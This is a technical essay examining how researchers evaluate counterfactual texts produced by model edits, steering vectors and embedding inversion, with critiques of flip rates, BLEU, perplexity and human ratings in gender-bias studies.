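Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that Gumbel noise is an assumption. Other sampling methods give each token the same probability as Gumbel sampling does but lead to different counterfactuals.

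For example, a sampler can divide the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as the token's probability, and pick the token whose segment contains a random number. Suppose "he" has the first 40%, "she" the next 40% and "they" the last 20%. An edit removes "they" and divides its share equally between the other two. If the random number is 0.45, the sampler picks "she" before the edit and "he" after it, because the segment for "he" now reaches 0.5. The edit didn't favour "he" over "she", and listing the tokens in another order would have given a different result.

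With Gumbel noise, an edit can replace a token only with one whose probability it has multiplied by a larger factor, a property called counterfactual stability. Ravfogel and colleagues cite Chatzi and colleagues (2024), who compared the two samplers and found that Gumbel noise kept the counterfactuals closer to the originals.

Other kinds of noise are also stable, and they can produce different counterfactuals when there are more than two tokens. Ravfogel and colleagues show that the noise must be Gumbel if we assume that each token's score gets independent noise from one distribution and the sampler picks the token with the highest total. They borrow this assumption from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of how people choose. Generated text can't confirm the assumption, because any given text has the same probability under all the competing samplers, both before and after the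 edit.

Researchers who generate the text themselves know the sampler and can write it to use Gumbel noise. Fixing the random seed may not be enough, because the result depends on how the software turns random numbers into tokens. A biography written by a person never had any sampling noise, so its counterfactual is meaningful only to the extent that it is reasonable to treat the text as if the model had sampled it with Gumbel noise.

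### What common edits change by accident

Ravfogel and colleagues used shared-noise pairs to measure how much an edit changes text unrelated to its purpose. Besides steering by gender, they tested MEMIT, which they used to rewrite single facts in a model's weights. They edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris, and koalas in New Zealand instead of Australia. They used GPT2-XL because they couldn't get MEMIT to work on LLaMA3-8b. For LLaMA3-8b, they also tested a steering method meant to make it more truthful, and Meta's instruction-tuned version of the model.

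For every edit, they had the original model continue the openings of 500 Wikipedia sentences, inferred the noise, and generated again with the edited model. They computed the edit distance between the two texts, which is the number of changes needed to turn one into the other, relative to length. A perfectly targeted edit should leave nearly all of these sentences unchanged.

The two MEMIT edits came closest, with distances of 10–15%. The paper gives the other distances only in a chart, but it also prints five randomly chosen pairs for each edit. I counted how many of these continuations stayed exactly the same:

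| Edit | Model | Unchanged, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Louvre to Rome | GPT2-XL | 4 |
| Koalas to New Zealand | GPT2-XL | 4 |
| Gender | GPT2-XL | 0 |
| Gender | LLaMA3-8b | 0 |
| Truthfulness | LLaMA3-8b | 0 |
| Instruction tuning | LLaMA3-8b | 0 |

Five pairs is a small sample, but the GPT2-XL rows use the same five original texts, so the contrast there is hard to dismiss. In one LLaMA3-8b pair, the gender edit changed a moth species' location from Sri Lanka to New Guinea.

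The gender edit was MiMiC, fitted on 15,000 pairs of biographies of male and female professors. Using a single profession is sensible because it keeps occupational differences between women and men out of the edit. One weakness is that Ravfogel and colleagues appear to have fitted the edit on averages over each biography's tokens and then applied it to single tokens, whose states vary much more.

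They also print five pairs for biographies. The edit should have turned men into women, but none of the edited continuations contains "she". In one pair, the original continuation contains "She can be reached at", while the edited one refers to Dr. Ingo Holzinger as "he". In another, the edit changes Jonathan Fleischmann's field and city from education in Chicago to microbiology in San Francisco. The prompts may be part of the reason gender doesn't flip, since they contain names like Jonathan that the edit can't remove from the text. Five pairs are too few to estimate how often the edit flips gender, but anyone using this setup should measure that rate before looking for side effects.

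In another test, Ravfogel and colleagues took 75 generated texts that mentioned both the Louvre and Paris, and computed their counterparts under the edit that moves the Louvre to Rome. Of the counterparts, 54.6% put the museum in Rome and 45.4% kept it in Paris. The second figure is not the edit's general failure rate, because all 75 original texts had said Paris, so the noise inferred from them favoured "Paris", just as it favoured "he" above.

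Where the city did change, other details often changed too. In one text, Bernard le Gendre founds the Louvre in Paris in 1308. In the counterfactual, Pope Hadrian founds it in Rome in 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues can't tell whether the edit damaged other knowledge or the model associates Rome with popes. I wouldn't call the second case damage, because it would be a reasonable consequence of the new location.

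### One changed token changes the rest

Edit distance can't distinguish an edit that changes many tokens directly from one that changes a single early token and thereby alters the rest. In one GPT2-XL text, the Belfast Agreement has come under pressure "from both the Irish government and Brussels". With the gender edit, the text is identical up to "and", but continues with "the British government". From there on, the model is continuing a different sentence, so it would have written something else even if the edit had been switched off at that point.

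Shared noise helps little after such a change, because each noise value is tied to a position. "Brussels" is shorter than "the British government", so noise that helped choose the end of the sentence in one text applies to the middle of it in the other. The two texts are then probably not much more alike than independent samples.

A simple precaution is to record the first token that differs in each pair. Both runs have the same text before that token, so the edit alone must have caused the difference. The edit is reasonably well targeted if these first differing tokens are mostly pronouns, but not if they are mostly place names, even if the pronouns flip later.

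Alternatively, we can stop the texts from diverging by using the same text in both conditions. Im and colleagues run the model over one fixed response under two conditions and compare the next-token probabilities at every position. They vary the prompt, but the comparison also works for an edited hidden state. For example, one could feed the model an existing biography with and without the edit, then measure how the probability of "she" changes wherever the biography has a pronoun and how the probability of "nursing" changes wherever it names a field.

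This comparison produces numbers but no counterfactual text. It also puts the edit at a disadvantage after the first pronoun, because the biography in the model's context still says "he", and it misses effects that build up over several sentences. I would still run it first because it requires no sampling and no assumption about noise.

### Sharing noise between meanings instead of tokens

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* proposes a different remedy, which keeps the shared noise but applies it to a text's meaning. In the paper's toy example, the player in an adventure game hides from a bear by choosing option 2. In another scene, with a lion, option 2 means confronting it. Noise inferred from the first choice favours the token "2", so token-level pairing makes a cautious player more likely to confront the lion, even though the counterfactual should preserve the player's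 caution.

For biographies, the meaning in question could be the person's profession. The method has three steps:

1. Classify the original text, for example as being about a journalist, and infer the noise behind "journalist" instead of the noise behind every token.
2. Combine this noise with the edited model's probabilities for each profession, which gives the counterfactual profession.
3. Sample continuations from the edited model, and favour those that fit this profession.

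If *a* is a continuation and *y'* is the counterfactual profession, the last step uses

$$P(a \mid y') \propto P(y' \mid a)\, P(a)$$

where *P*(*a*) is the edited model's probability of writing *a*, and *P*(*y'* | *a*) is the classifier's probability that *a* describes someone in that profession. The profession isn't locked. It changes if the edit makes another one sufficiently more likely, in the same way that "he" gives way to "she".

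The paper tests this on 250 biographies, using GPT2-XL with a MiMiC gender edit and the first eight tokens as the prompt. With token-level pairing, the most probable profession changed in 40% of cases, compared with 4% for the abstract method. When GPT-4o mini grouped the texts by topic instead, the rates were 38% and 12%. The two methods produced similar pronouns, so the abstract method kept the profession more often without undoing the gender edit.

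In one example, the original text is about a male reporter from New Jersey. In the token-level counterfactual, he becomes a woman with a law degree, and the classifier labels her an attorney. In the abstract counterfactual, he becomes Ms. Williams, a reporter for public television.

The gap between 40% and 4% suggests that most profession changes in token-level pairs have little to do with gender. Once the texts diverge, the model generates a profession again, and the new one can differ by chance. This matters when such pairs are used as evidence of stereotypes.

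But the comparison is biased in favor of the abstract method, because the classifier that scores the texts also helps select them. The classifier also makes mistakes. For example, the supposed attorney is currently the managing editor of a weekly column, which sounds more like journalism.

The method also controls only the attributes captured by the chosen categories. Schools, dates and employers are generated anew each time, and Ms. Williams shares little with the original reporter beyond the prompt and the job. Someone who wants to know whether gender affects which school appears would have to make the school a category. The method is slow because it needs many samples for every text, and each configuration took about four hours on one GPU.

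### Whether the model computes from the edited state

Suppose the continuations switch to "she" and little else changes. This could be because the edited state represents a woman and the model continued from it, or just because the edit made the model more likely to write the word "she".

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, show that a model does not always compute from an edit to its hidden state. They begin with a case where it does. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a puzzle in which it reads a series of moves and writes down the position after each one. Part of the position is a bit, 0 or 1, that depends on the order of the moves. They flipped this bit in the hidden state but left the written text unchanged.

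If the model computes from its hidden state, it should apply the next move to the flipped bit. It did so in 80% of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after comparable edits in random directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match, so the edit hadn't just pushed the model towards a particular answer. The same edit didn't have this effect in models that hadn't learned to write down the intermediate positions.

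Shih and colleagues then tested function vectors, an established steering method. These are the average outputs of certain attention heads while a model performs a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. The prompts contained ten examples with the answers shuffled, so they no longer demonstrated the task, and the researchers checked whether the vector restored the right behaviour. For comparison, they took the hidden states from the same prompt with correct examples and inserted them at every remaining layer.

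In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector achieved 82% of the yardstick's effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, on a task of putting verbs into the past tense, it achieved 54%. Both count as successful steering by the usual standard, but the vectors were 26 and 77 times as long as the typical difference between the hidden states for shuffled and correct examples. When shortened to that length, they achieved less than 2%. Inserting the real hidden state from the correct prompt at that one layer had no greater effect.

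So the vector worked without recreating the state that the model reaches when it does the task normally. The effect vanished when Shih and colleagues subtracted the vector a few layers after adding it, so the model had not turned it into a lasting change by then. Much of the effect survived only when they subtracted the vector late in the network, where other vectors of the same length also began to affect the answer.

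The effect was also more specific in Llama, where only the right vector worked. In Qwen, a vector for another task did slightly better than the right one (67% of the yardstick), and even a random direction reached 18%.

Im and colleagues found a similar mismatch between states and behaviour. They trained a small network to edit a model's hidden states so that the model would respond as if someone had added a suggestion to the prompt or removed one. In a DeepSeek model, a version trained to reproduce the hidden states produced by the changed prompt closed 20.4% of the gap in next-token probabilities. Another version, trained to match the probabilities directly, closed 47.8%, although its hidden states were less like the real ones. In a Gemma model, imitating the hidden states could make the output worse than no edit.

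These results may not carry over to gender. Shih and colleagues examined one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, and they edited only the last token of the prompt. A mean-difference edit also has a natural length, the distance between the two group means. But people sometimes scale it up when the pronouns don't change, and edits to every generated token accumulate. A useful check is to compare the edit's length with the distance between the hidden states of a biography and its gender-swapped version. If the edit is twenty times longer, its output is weak evidence of how the model normally represents women.

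The puzzle experiment, in which the right answer depended on what came next, suggests a similar test for pronouns in biographies. One can edit the prompt once, then have the text mention a second person, as in "Her father was a carpenter, and". If the model computes from a state in which the subject is a woman, it should write "he" for the father and return to "she" for the subject, but if the edit merely favours the word "she", the model will write "she" for the father too. Since "Her" already gives away the subject's gender, one should also try versions that name the subject instead, and run all of them with a random edit of the same length.

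## Checking what the decoded text changed

An inverted biography replaces one that we already have, so we can compare the two directly. Five checks find most of what can go wrong, and they work best in this order:

1. **Flip rate.** Does the decoded text show the target gender?
2. **Reconstruction.** Which of its other changes also appear when the same inverter decodes the unedited vector?
3. **True counterfactual.** How close does it come to a version in which a person or a rule has changed only the gender?
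4. **Fluency.** Is it still readable and grammatical?
5. **Reading.** What do randomly chosen texts look like in full?

The flip rate comes first because an inverter that returned the original text unchanged would do well on every other measure. Reading the decoded text is slow, so it comes last, but it can reveal changes that the automatic measures don't count.

Studies that prompt language models to write counterfactuals usually evaluate them by flip rate, similarity and fluency, as *iFlip* (2026) does. Evaluating decoded text also requires comparing it with a reconstruction of the original text.

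### Flip rate

The usual flip rate counts texts. With *N* decoded texts and *g* for whatever assigns a gender to a text, it is

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[g(s'_i) = c'\big]$$

The bracket is 1 if the text shows the target gender and 0 otherwise. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser version that counts any change of label, which is fine for its tasks because they have two labels. If "unclear" is also a possible answer, the looser version would count texts in which the edit only made the gender unclear.

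Avitan and colleagues used people as *g*, though a classifier can also serve. Five native English speakers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, read originals next to decoded counterfactuals and marked the person in each text as male, female or unclear. There were 100 pairs for each edit and direction.

| Edit | Biographies of | Read as male, before → after | Read as female, before → after | Unclear after |
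|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMiC | women | 3% → 82% | 97% → 17% | 1% |
| MiMiC | men | 90% → 9% | 10% → 86% | 5% |
| MiMiC+ | women | 12% → 84% | 87% → 16% | 0% |
| MiMiC+ | men | 91% → 9% | 9% → 88% | 3% |
| LEACE | women | 11% → 66% | 85% → 26% | 8% |
| LEACE | men | 92% → 64% | 5% → 32% | 4% |

The flips after MiMiC are convincing, and the true rate may be slightly higher than the table shows. The readers agreed with the dataset's labels on the original texts only 85% to 97% of the time, so even perfect counterfactuals would not have reached 100%.

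The extra push in MiMiC+ raised the share of biographies flipped by two percentage points in each direction. With 100 texts, the margin of error is about seven points, so there is no good evidence that the push flips more biographies. It did make the off-target changes worse in the biography of the lawyer Barry Wax.

Avitan and colleagues confirm the flips with a chi-square test, which only shows whether the edit changed the distribution of readings. LEACE easily passes the same test even though it isn't supposed to flip anything, so the percentages are much better evidence of flips than the p-values.

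### The default gender after erasure

The readers judged about two-thirds of both the women's and the men's biographies to be about men. They answered "unclear" for only 8 of the women's biographies and 4 of the men's, though they should mostly have given that answer if LEACE's erasure had carried over into the text.

The edit seems to have broken the link with the original gender, since the share is nearly the same in both groups, although a remaining gap of ten points would be easy to miss with samples this small. The decoded texts still have a gender, so if the link is broken, something other than the original gender must determine it.

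The inverter has to write some pronoun, so when the vector favours neither, it may default to the one that was more common in its training data. The first part of its training used passages from Wikipedia, which has far more biographies of men than of women. The biographies in the second part were more balanced, and 52% of those short enough to analyse were about men.

The study didn't test this, and other explanations are possible. LEACE moves every text to the overall mean along the gender direction, but the inverter needn't switch from "she" to "he" at that point, whatever its training data. Some decoded texts also contradict themselves. One begins "She focuses her practice" and later mentions "Mr. Robinson", and we don't know how readers judged such texts. Readers never saw reconstructions, so we can't tell how often the inverter changes a woman to a man in the text without any edit.

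An easy way to test the default explanation is to decode the same erased vectors with a second inverter, fine-tuned on the gender-balanced biographies suggested earlier. If the share of men falls towards half, the first inverter's training was responsible. For now, anyone who decodes erased vectors to get gender-neutral biographies will probably get mostly biographies of men.

### Word counts against the reconstruction

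The flip rate doesn't show what else changed. The word lists of Avitan and colleagues, some of which came up earlier, rank words by how their frequency differs between two sets of texts, the decoded counterfactuals and the reconstructions. For a word *w*, the score is

$$\log \frac{p(w \mid \text{edited})}{p(w \mid \text{unedited})}$$

where each *p* is the word's share of all the words in that set. A positive score means that the word became more common after the edit. The paper derives the score as the difference between two values of pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word occurs under some condition than chance would predict. The word's overall frequency cancels out in the subtraction, which leaves this ratio. The paper calls it a log odds ratio, and for words that each make up a tiny share of the text, the two are practically the same.

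The ranking can place a rare word above a common one whose count rose far more. Avitan and colleagues add a smoothing term of 10⁻⁶ to avoid dividing by zero for words that never occur in the reconstructions, and they drop words that occur fewer than five times. Suppose, with made-up counts, that each set has 300,000 words. If "nurse" goes from 600 occurrences to 1,200, its score is log 2, or 0.7. If "wallpapers" goes from zero to six, its score with the smoothing term added to both shares is log 21, or 3.0, which puts it far above "nurse".

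This probably explains why strings of digits rank so high in the published lists. Dividing each score by its standard error would fix the problem. In the example, "nurse" would then score about 14 and "wallpapers" less than 2.

The lists are still informative where related words increase or decrease together. After a male-to-female MiMiC+ edit, "maternity", "parenting", "holistic" and "nurses" are among the thirty words that increase most, while "engineer" and "developer" are among those that decrease most. After a female-to-male edit, "chairman" and "nephrology" increase, and "elementary" and "assisting" decrease.

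The lists also make individual examples more convincing. After a MiMiC edit, the board that certified the pediatrician Dr. Ahn became an academy of nurse practitioners. After a MiMiC+ edit, a man in Fayetteville, Arkansas, with the credentials "MD" became a woman with "RN" (registered nurse). Either change could be an accident of decoding. But "practitioners" is also on the MiMiC+ list, next to "nurses", so the shift towards nursing isn't limited to these two people.

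Neither "she" nor "her" is among the thirty words that increase most after a male-to-female MiMiC edit, although "colleagues" and "upon" are. This is hard to explain, because if 86% of these texts read as biographies of women, "she" should have gone from rare to almost universal. I would check the counting code before relying on the exact order of the words in the lists.

Word counts also miss any change that leaves the totals the same. In the opening example, the edit and the inverter together swapped Emory with Houston, and each name still occurs once. To catch this, we have to compare texts one at a time. For every name, place, date and degree in the original, we can record whether the reconstruction and the counterfactual each kept it.

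Suppose that out of 1,000 such facts, 150 are missing only from the counterfactual and 60 are missing only from the reconstruction. The difference, 90, is a fairer estimate of how many facts the edit removed than the full 150, because decoding errors vary from vector to vector and the 60 indicate how often a fact goes missing by chance. This estimate assumes that the inverter makes about as many chance errors on edited vectors as on real ones.

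### Comparison with a true counterfactual

The reconstruction shows what the inverter does without an edit, but not what the correct counterfactual text would be. For gender, a rule that swaps pronouns and titles can produce that text. Saillenfest applied such a rule to 628 test biographies of under 32 tokens, then edited the embeddings of the originals in several ways and compared the decoded texts with the rule-swapped ones.

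His flip rate is the share of gender words, rather than texts, that match the target gender after decoding. These words include "he", "his", "Mr", "she" and "her". Besides BLEU, the table gives BERTScore, which compares the texts' word vectors, so similar meaning raises the score. "Linear OT" is MiMiC.

| What the inverter decodes | BLEU | BERTScore | Flip rate (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the true counterfactual | 78.68 | .98 | .98 |
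| Mean-difference edit | 61.00 | .97 | .46 |
| Linear OT | 60.45 | .97 | .65 |
| MUtE | 32.93 | .93 | .85 |
| Linear approximation of MUtE | 31.18 | .93 | .92 |

The first row involves no edit. Saillenfest encoded the version the rule produced and decoded it, so the row shows roughly the best result any edit could achieve with this inverter. Its BLEU score is 21 points below perfect because of inversion error.

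His own method, MUtE, flips more gender words than the two older edits but has about half their BLEU score. He attributes this to a failure of the older edits, which in his view hardly change the vector, so the inverter returns nearly the original text and the overlap is high. MUtE's lower overlap would then be the result of a thorough edit.

BLEU gives high scores to unedited copies. The sentence about the man with degrees from Mercyhurst College and the University of South Carolina differs from its counterfactual by only three words, so it scores about 79 against that counterfactual with no changes. An unedited reconstruction, which would also contain the inverter's usual mistakes, might score around 60, which is what the older edits score. This is only a rough guess, because the table has no row for the unedited reconstruction.

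But failing to flip a pronoun can't *raise* the score, because the reference text has the new pronouns. A perfect flip of the Mercyhurst sentence would score 100 instead of 79. MUtE gets more gender words right than Linear OT and still ends up 27 points lower, so it must have lost those points on the rest of the text. The first row also shows that the inverter can produce almost all the right pronouns without sacrificing the overlap. (In his discussion, Saillenfest refers to overlap with the source text instead of the true counterfactual. If that is what he measured, the older edits did gain from leaving pronouns alone, but only by a few words per text.)

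The printed examples are consistent with this. After the MUtE edit, the decoded text placed Mercyhurst College in a different state and added a new university. In another biography, a researcher who applies game theory to queueing networks now applies it to "stochastic queueing game networks". Linear OT kept the facts in the first text almost intact, apart from a stray "Tri Carolina" at the end, but it called the subject "He" while referring to "her" degrees.

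Kalyvas and colleagues align the original with the new text and compute the share of word changes that fall on words people had marked as relevant. If we treat gender words as the relevant ones and ignore punctuation, Linear OT makes four changes to the Mercyhurst sentence, two of them on gender words, which gives 0.5. MUtE makes about fifteen, three on gender words, which gives 0.2. The measure doesn't penalise missed flips, so it is only meaningful alongside a flip rate.

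The encoder may associate gender with more than pronouns and titles, in which case a correct edit could lose points unfairly. This would defend MUtE when the decoded text adds a reference to nursing, but not when it moves a college to another state.

It is less clear why MUtE scrambles facts, but the damage seems to come from the main, linear part of its map, which presumably shifts directions that have little to do with gender. MUtE adjusts every coordinate separately, which could add small irregularities that vec2text handles badly. These don't seem to be the main cause, because the linear approximation that Saillenfest fitted by regression should smooth out most of them, yet its texts are just as scrambled.

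A fairly easy experiment could settle the disagreement by strengthening Linear OT until it flips 85% of gender words and then measuring BLEU again. If the score falls to about 33, Saillenfest is right that the older edits score well only because they change too little. If it stays well above 33, MUtE damages the text more than the flip requires.

### Measuring the intended change separately

BERTScore hardly reflects that the decoded texts get people's universities wrong. The scores are close, at .97 for Linear OT and .93 for MUtE.

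Research on style transfer, which aims to make a text more polite or formal without changing its content, faces the same difficulty. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, built a test set with two rewrites of each sentence, one that changes the style heavily but keeps the content and one that stays closer to the original wording but contains an error. For example, the faulty rewrite of a headline about the presidents of China and Brazil having lunch replaces the Brazilian president with the Brazilian first lady. On this test set, many common similarity scores did not correlate with people's judgements of whether the content was preserved.

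Scores that compare the decoded text with the original treat the intended change and an error in the same way. Pauli and colleagues conclude that a measure of content must take the intended change into account. For gender, this is simple to do by replacing "he" and "she" with the same placeholder in both texts, doing the same for other gendered words and first names, and then computing BLEU. A copy of the original scores 100, and any lost points come from off-target changes. The flip rate measures how often the intended change was made.

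Two averages can still mislead because they don't show whether the same texts pass both tests. If 85% of texts flip and 85% keep everything else, the share that do both could be anywhere from 70% to 85%. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) changes a review's opinion of one aspect and tries to leave the others alone. It therefore also reports the share of texts that pass both tests. The paper computes most of its quality scores only on texts that pass a filter, and reports how many texts were left. A decoding pipeline that discards failures should also report how many texts remain, since strict filtering can make any method look good.

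### Why 65% and 82–86% don't conflict

Linear OT and MiMiC are the same edit. Saillenfest found that it flipped 65% of gender words, while Avitan and colleagues found that it flipped 82% to 86% of biographies. These percentages measure different things, so the gap doesn't mean that either implemented the edit badly.

The two rates differ mainly because one counts gender words and the other counts whole texts. In the text about the man with "her" degrees, two of the three gender words flipped, but a reader must give one answer for the whole text. If every biography were like this one, the word-based rate would be 67%, and the text-based rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on how readers resolve the contradiction. In the random sample that Avitan and colleagues print, MiMiC flipped 9 of 11 gender words (82%) and 3 of 4 biographies (75%). Readers can also use first names and context,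 which the word list leaves out. The word list also includes pronouns for other people, such as the subject's father, that shouldn't flip.

The inverters differ too. Avitan and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on biographies, where a sentence with "she" is usually followed by one with "her", so it may have learned to keep the pronouns consistent. Saillenfest's biographies are also shorter, and he reports a single combined number for both directions.

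The two flip rates also have different upper limits. Decoding true counterfactuals gives 98% on his scale, whereas readers identified the gender of some groups of original biographies only 85% of the time. Comparing the two pipelines would require running both on the same biographies and computing both flip rates for each pipeline.

### The cost of a higher flip rate

No edit in Saillenfest's table is best at both flipping gender and preserving the rest. Quite different methods show a similar trade-off. *Macro* (2026) trains models to write counterfactuals in several languages, with one reward for flipping a label and another for keeping the edit small. Without the second reward, the flip rate rose in every language, but the edits became much larger and the texts less fluent. When Kalyvas and colleagues asked a model to name the decisive words before changing them, the texts stayed closer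 to the originals, but fewer of them changed the model's prediction.

One can trace the trade-off in edited embeddings by varying the strength of the edit. In *ctELM*, Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026) did this for summaries of clinical trials. Their decoder is a language model that takes the embedding as part of its prompt. They added a vector for the sex of the trial's participants to the embedding, scaled the result back to length 1, decoded it, and had another model extract the sex from the text.

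Weak edits gave a mix of trials with only men, only women, or both, and an edit strength of about 1 changed nearly all 50 test trials. The researchers also re-encoded each decoded text and measured its similarity to the edited vector. The similarity stayed fairly high as the strength increased, but dropped somewhat when the change was complete.

That last measurement is worth adding to any pipeline because it needs no reference text or reader. A low value means the decoder failed to match the edited vector, but a high value doesn't mean the text preserved the original. For example, if an edit moves a biography towards family law, an inverter that faithfully writes about family law will get a high similarity.

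A single flip rate and a single BLEU score are therefore weak evidence that one edit is better than another. A better method is to decode a few hundred texts at several edit strengths, plot the flip rate against the masked BLEU score, and compare edits at equal flip rates.

### Fluency and perplexity

The usual automatic measure of fluency is perplexity, which is low if a language model finds the text predictable. With *n* tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, it is

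$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. Avitan and colleagues measured it with two models:

| Biographies | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.62 | 104.67 |
| Reconstructed | 18.17 | 52.58 |
| After LEACE | 18.82 | 53.42 |
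| After MiMiC | 18.29 | 51.55 |
| After MiMiC+ | 19.14 | 48.84 |

The decoded biographies had lower perplexity than the ones people wrote. Avitan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that inversion simplifies the text, which is more sensible than concluding that it improves fluency. An unusual surname or a small college is hard to predict, so replacing it with a common one lowers the perplexity but makes the biography wrong.

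Repetition also lowers perplexity without improving the text, as Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) found in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*. They also found that short texts tend to have higher perplexity than long ones. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) abandoned perplexity as a measure for text from edited models, because a model assigns high probability to a token that has just appeared twenty times in a row. The reconstructed biographies contain milder repetition. One lists "Latin American Studies" twice in a row as a place of publication, and another uses "best practices" three times in one sentence.

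Comparing the edited texts with the reconstructed ones is more useful, since both have been through the inverter. The differences in perplexity are small, so the edits seem to add little of the disfluency that perplexity detects. Even here, the two models rank the edits differently, with MiMiC+ having the highest perplexity of the three under Mistral and the lowest under GPT-2.

The type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words, is an easily computed supplement to other measures. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures with fluency ratings from a large language model, which the researchers had checked against their own ratings. The type-token ratio tracked fluency better than perplexity did. The paper also found that steering methods that successfully introduced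 a topic made the text markedly less fluent, partly through repetition. The ratio falls as texts get longer, so it is only suitable for comparing texts of similar length.

### What the readers thought of the quality

The same five readers also compared each original with its decoded counterfactual for readability and grammar. The counts don't support Avitan and colleagues' conclusion that the counterfactuals kept the originals' quality in most conditions, except for readability when MiMiC or MiMiC+ changed women in the text to men.

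| Edit | Biographies of | Readability: original better / decoded better / same | Grammar: original better / decoded better / same |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | women | 55 / 16 / 29 | 36 / 16 / 48 |
| LEACE | men | 52 / 28 / 20 | 29 / 13 / 58 |
| MiMiC | women | 71 / 21 / 8 | 37 / 6 / 57 |
| MiMiC | men | 41 / 44 / 15 | 30 / 18 / 52 |
| MiMiC+ | women | 76 / 14 / 10 | 38 / 13 / 49 |
| MiMiC+ | men | 41 / 46 / 13 | 34 / 21 / 45 |

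The problem is that the test counts ties against the original. It checks whether readers preferred the original in more than half of all 100 comparisons, including those they rated "same". For grammar after MiMiC on women's biographies, 57 comparisons were ties, so the original could not have reached half even if readers had preferred it in the other 43. The test gives a p-value of 1.00.

Excluding ties, readers preferred the original's grammar by 37 to 6. If they had no preference, a result that lopsided would occur less than once in a million. The original led on grammar in all six conditions. Four of the leads are too large to attribute to chance, and the two for men's biographies after MiMiC and MiMiC+ are borderline. On readability, the original led clearly in four conditions and was about even in the other two.

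Even without the problem of ties, a high p-value would only mean that the test had failed to find a difference. (The published paper describes these p-values as evidence *for* a preference for the original. This is a slip, as the earlier version by Avitan and colleagues has "no significant preference".)

Decoding made the texts worse, but it is hard to tell how much of the loss comes from the edit. Readers compared the counterfactuals with the originals, not with reconstructions, so the loss includes inversion error. MiMiC texts lost on readability by 71 to 21 when the original was about a woman, but were even with the originals when it was about a man. The same inverter produced both sets, which suggests that inversion error doesn't explain all of the loss. Agreement between readers was low on both questions, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23 and 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

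A more serious gap is that nobody asked the readers whether the other facts had stayed the same. Their instructions include a worked example in which a male lawyer handles estates, trusts and guardianships. In the counterfactual, a female lawyer handles "a variety of medical matters", including elder care and medical malpractice. The sample answers rate the two texts as equally readable and equally grammatical, and the gender as changed from male to female, so the counterfactual does perfectly on all three questions even though the lawyer's practice area also changed.

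### Reading a random sample

Someone has to read the texts to find such changes. The sample should be random, because a reader looking for a striking stereotype among thousands of decoded biographies can easily find one. Avitan and colleagues print twelve randomly chosen pairs of reconstructed and edited biographies, and in all twelve the two texts differ in more than gender.

A sample of twelve decoded texts can easily miss a fault. If a fault affects 5% of the texts, a random sample of twelve has a 46% chance of including an affected text, and a sample of sixty has a 95% chance.

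The reader also needs to see the original text, the text decoded without the edit, and the text decoded with it. In one printed pair, a man with a doctorate from Penn State's "Smeath School of Business" becomes a woman with one from its "Smeal" school. Smeal is the real name, so the inverter probably got it wrong without the edit and right with it. A reader who didn't know the school and couldn't see the original might think the edit changed the name. The research interests also differ. His include data mining and information security, while hers include e-health and patient satisfaction. This difference could reflect a stereotype or be an accident, and only more examples of the same kind could show which.

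Errors in the rest of the text help a reader judge how seriously to take a suspicious change. When the doctor in Fayetteville became a nurse, his name also changed from Robert L. Firstseine to Firstbornee L. Roberts, and his licence number from 67 to 325. Because these other details changed too, "RN" deserves little weight by itself. Dr. Ahn's biography is a somewhat stronger example because the certifying body changed while the medical school and its university stayed the same.

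It helps to sort every difference between the reconstruction and the counterfactual into categories, such as gender words, details that might be associated with gender, unrelated facts, and rewording. Two people should do this independently, because they may disagree about which details might be associated with gender.

Decoded text can be plausible without being accurate. Ondov and colleagues asked two medical experts to tell real trial summaries from decoded ones. Texts from a vec2text model that the researchers had fine-tuned on such summaries fooled the experts in 1 of 50 pairs. Texts from the researchers' own decoder fooled them in 44% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But those texts were decoded from averages of two embeddings and described trials that never took place.

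The same kind of test could show whether an edit changes more than names, pronouns and titles. Readers would see a reconstruction and its counterfactual with those words hidden, along with the original text with the same words hidden, and say which of the two decoded texts came from the edited vector. If they do no better than chance, the edit has probably added few other changes that a person would notice.

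## How decoding error enters a concept-effect estimate

If a decoded biography names the wrong college, the estimated effect of gender on a classifier may not change, because the classifier may ignore colleges. But a missing "Dr." could change the classifier's output a great deal. To estimate a concept effect, we therefore have to measure decoding errors by how much they change the classifier's score.

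### The bias of the simplest estimates

Suppose we want to know how gender affects an occupation classifier's score for "physician", where the score *m* is the probability it gives to that occupation. We start from a male doctor's biography, with made-up scores:

| Text | Score for "physician" |
|---|---|
| Original, *s* | 0.80 |
| True counterfactual, *s\** | 0.70 |
| Reconstruction, *r* | 0.75 |
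| Decoded counterfactual, *s'* | 0.63 |

The true counterfactual describes a woman and is otherwise identical to the original, so the true effect of gender for this biography, τ, is −0.10. Usually nobody has *s\**, and the naive estimate uses the decoded text in its place:

$$m(s') - m(s) = \underbrace{m(s^*) - m(s)}_{\tau} + \underbrace{m(s') - m(s^*)}_{b_1}$$

The error of the edited text, $b_1$, is −0.07, so the naive estimate is −0.17, which overstates the effect by 70%.

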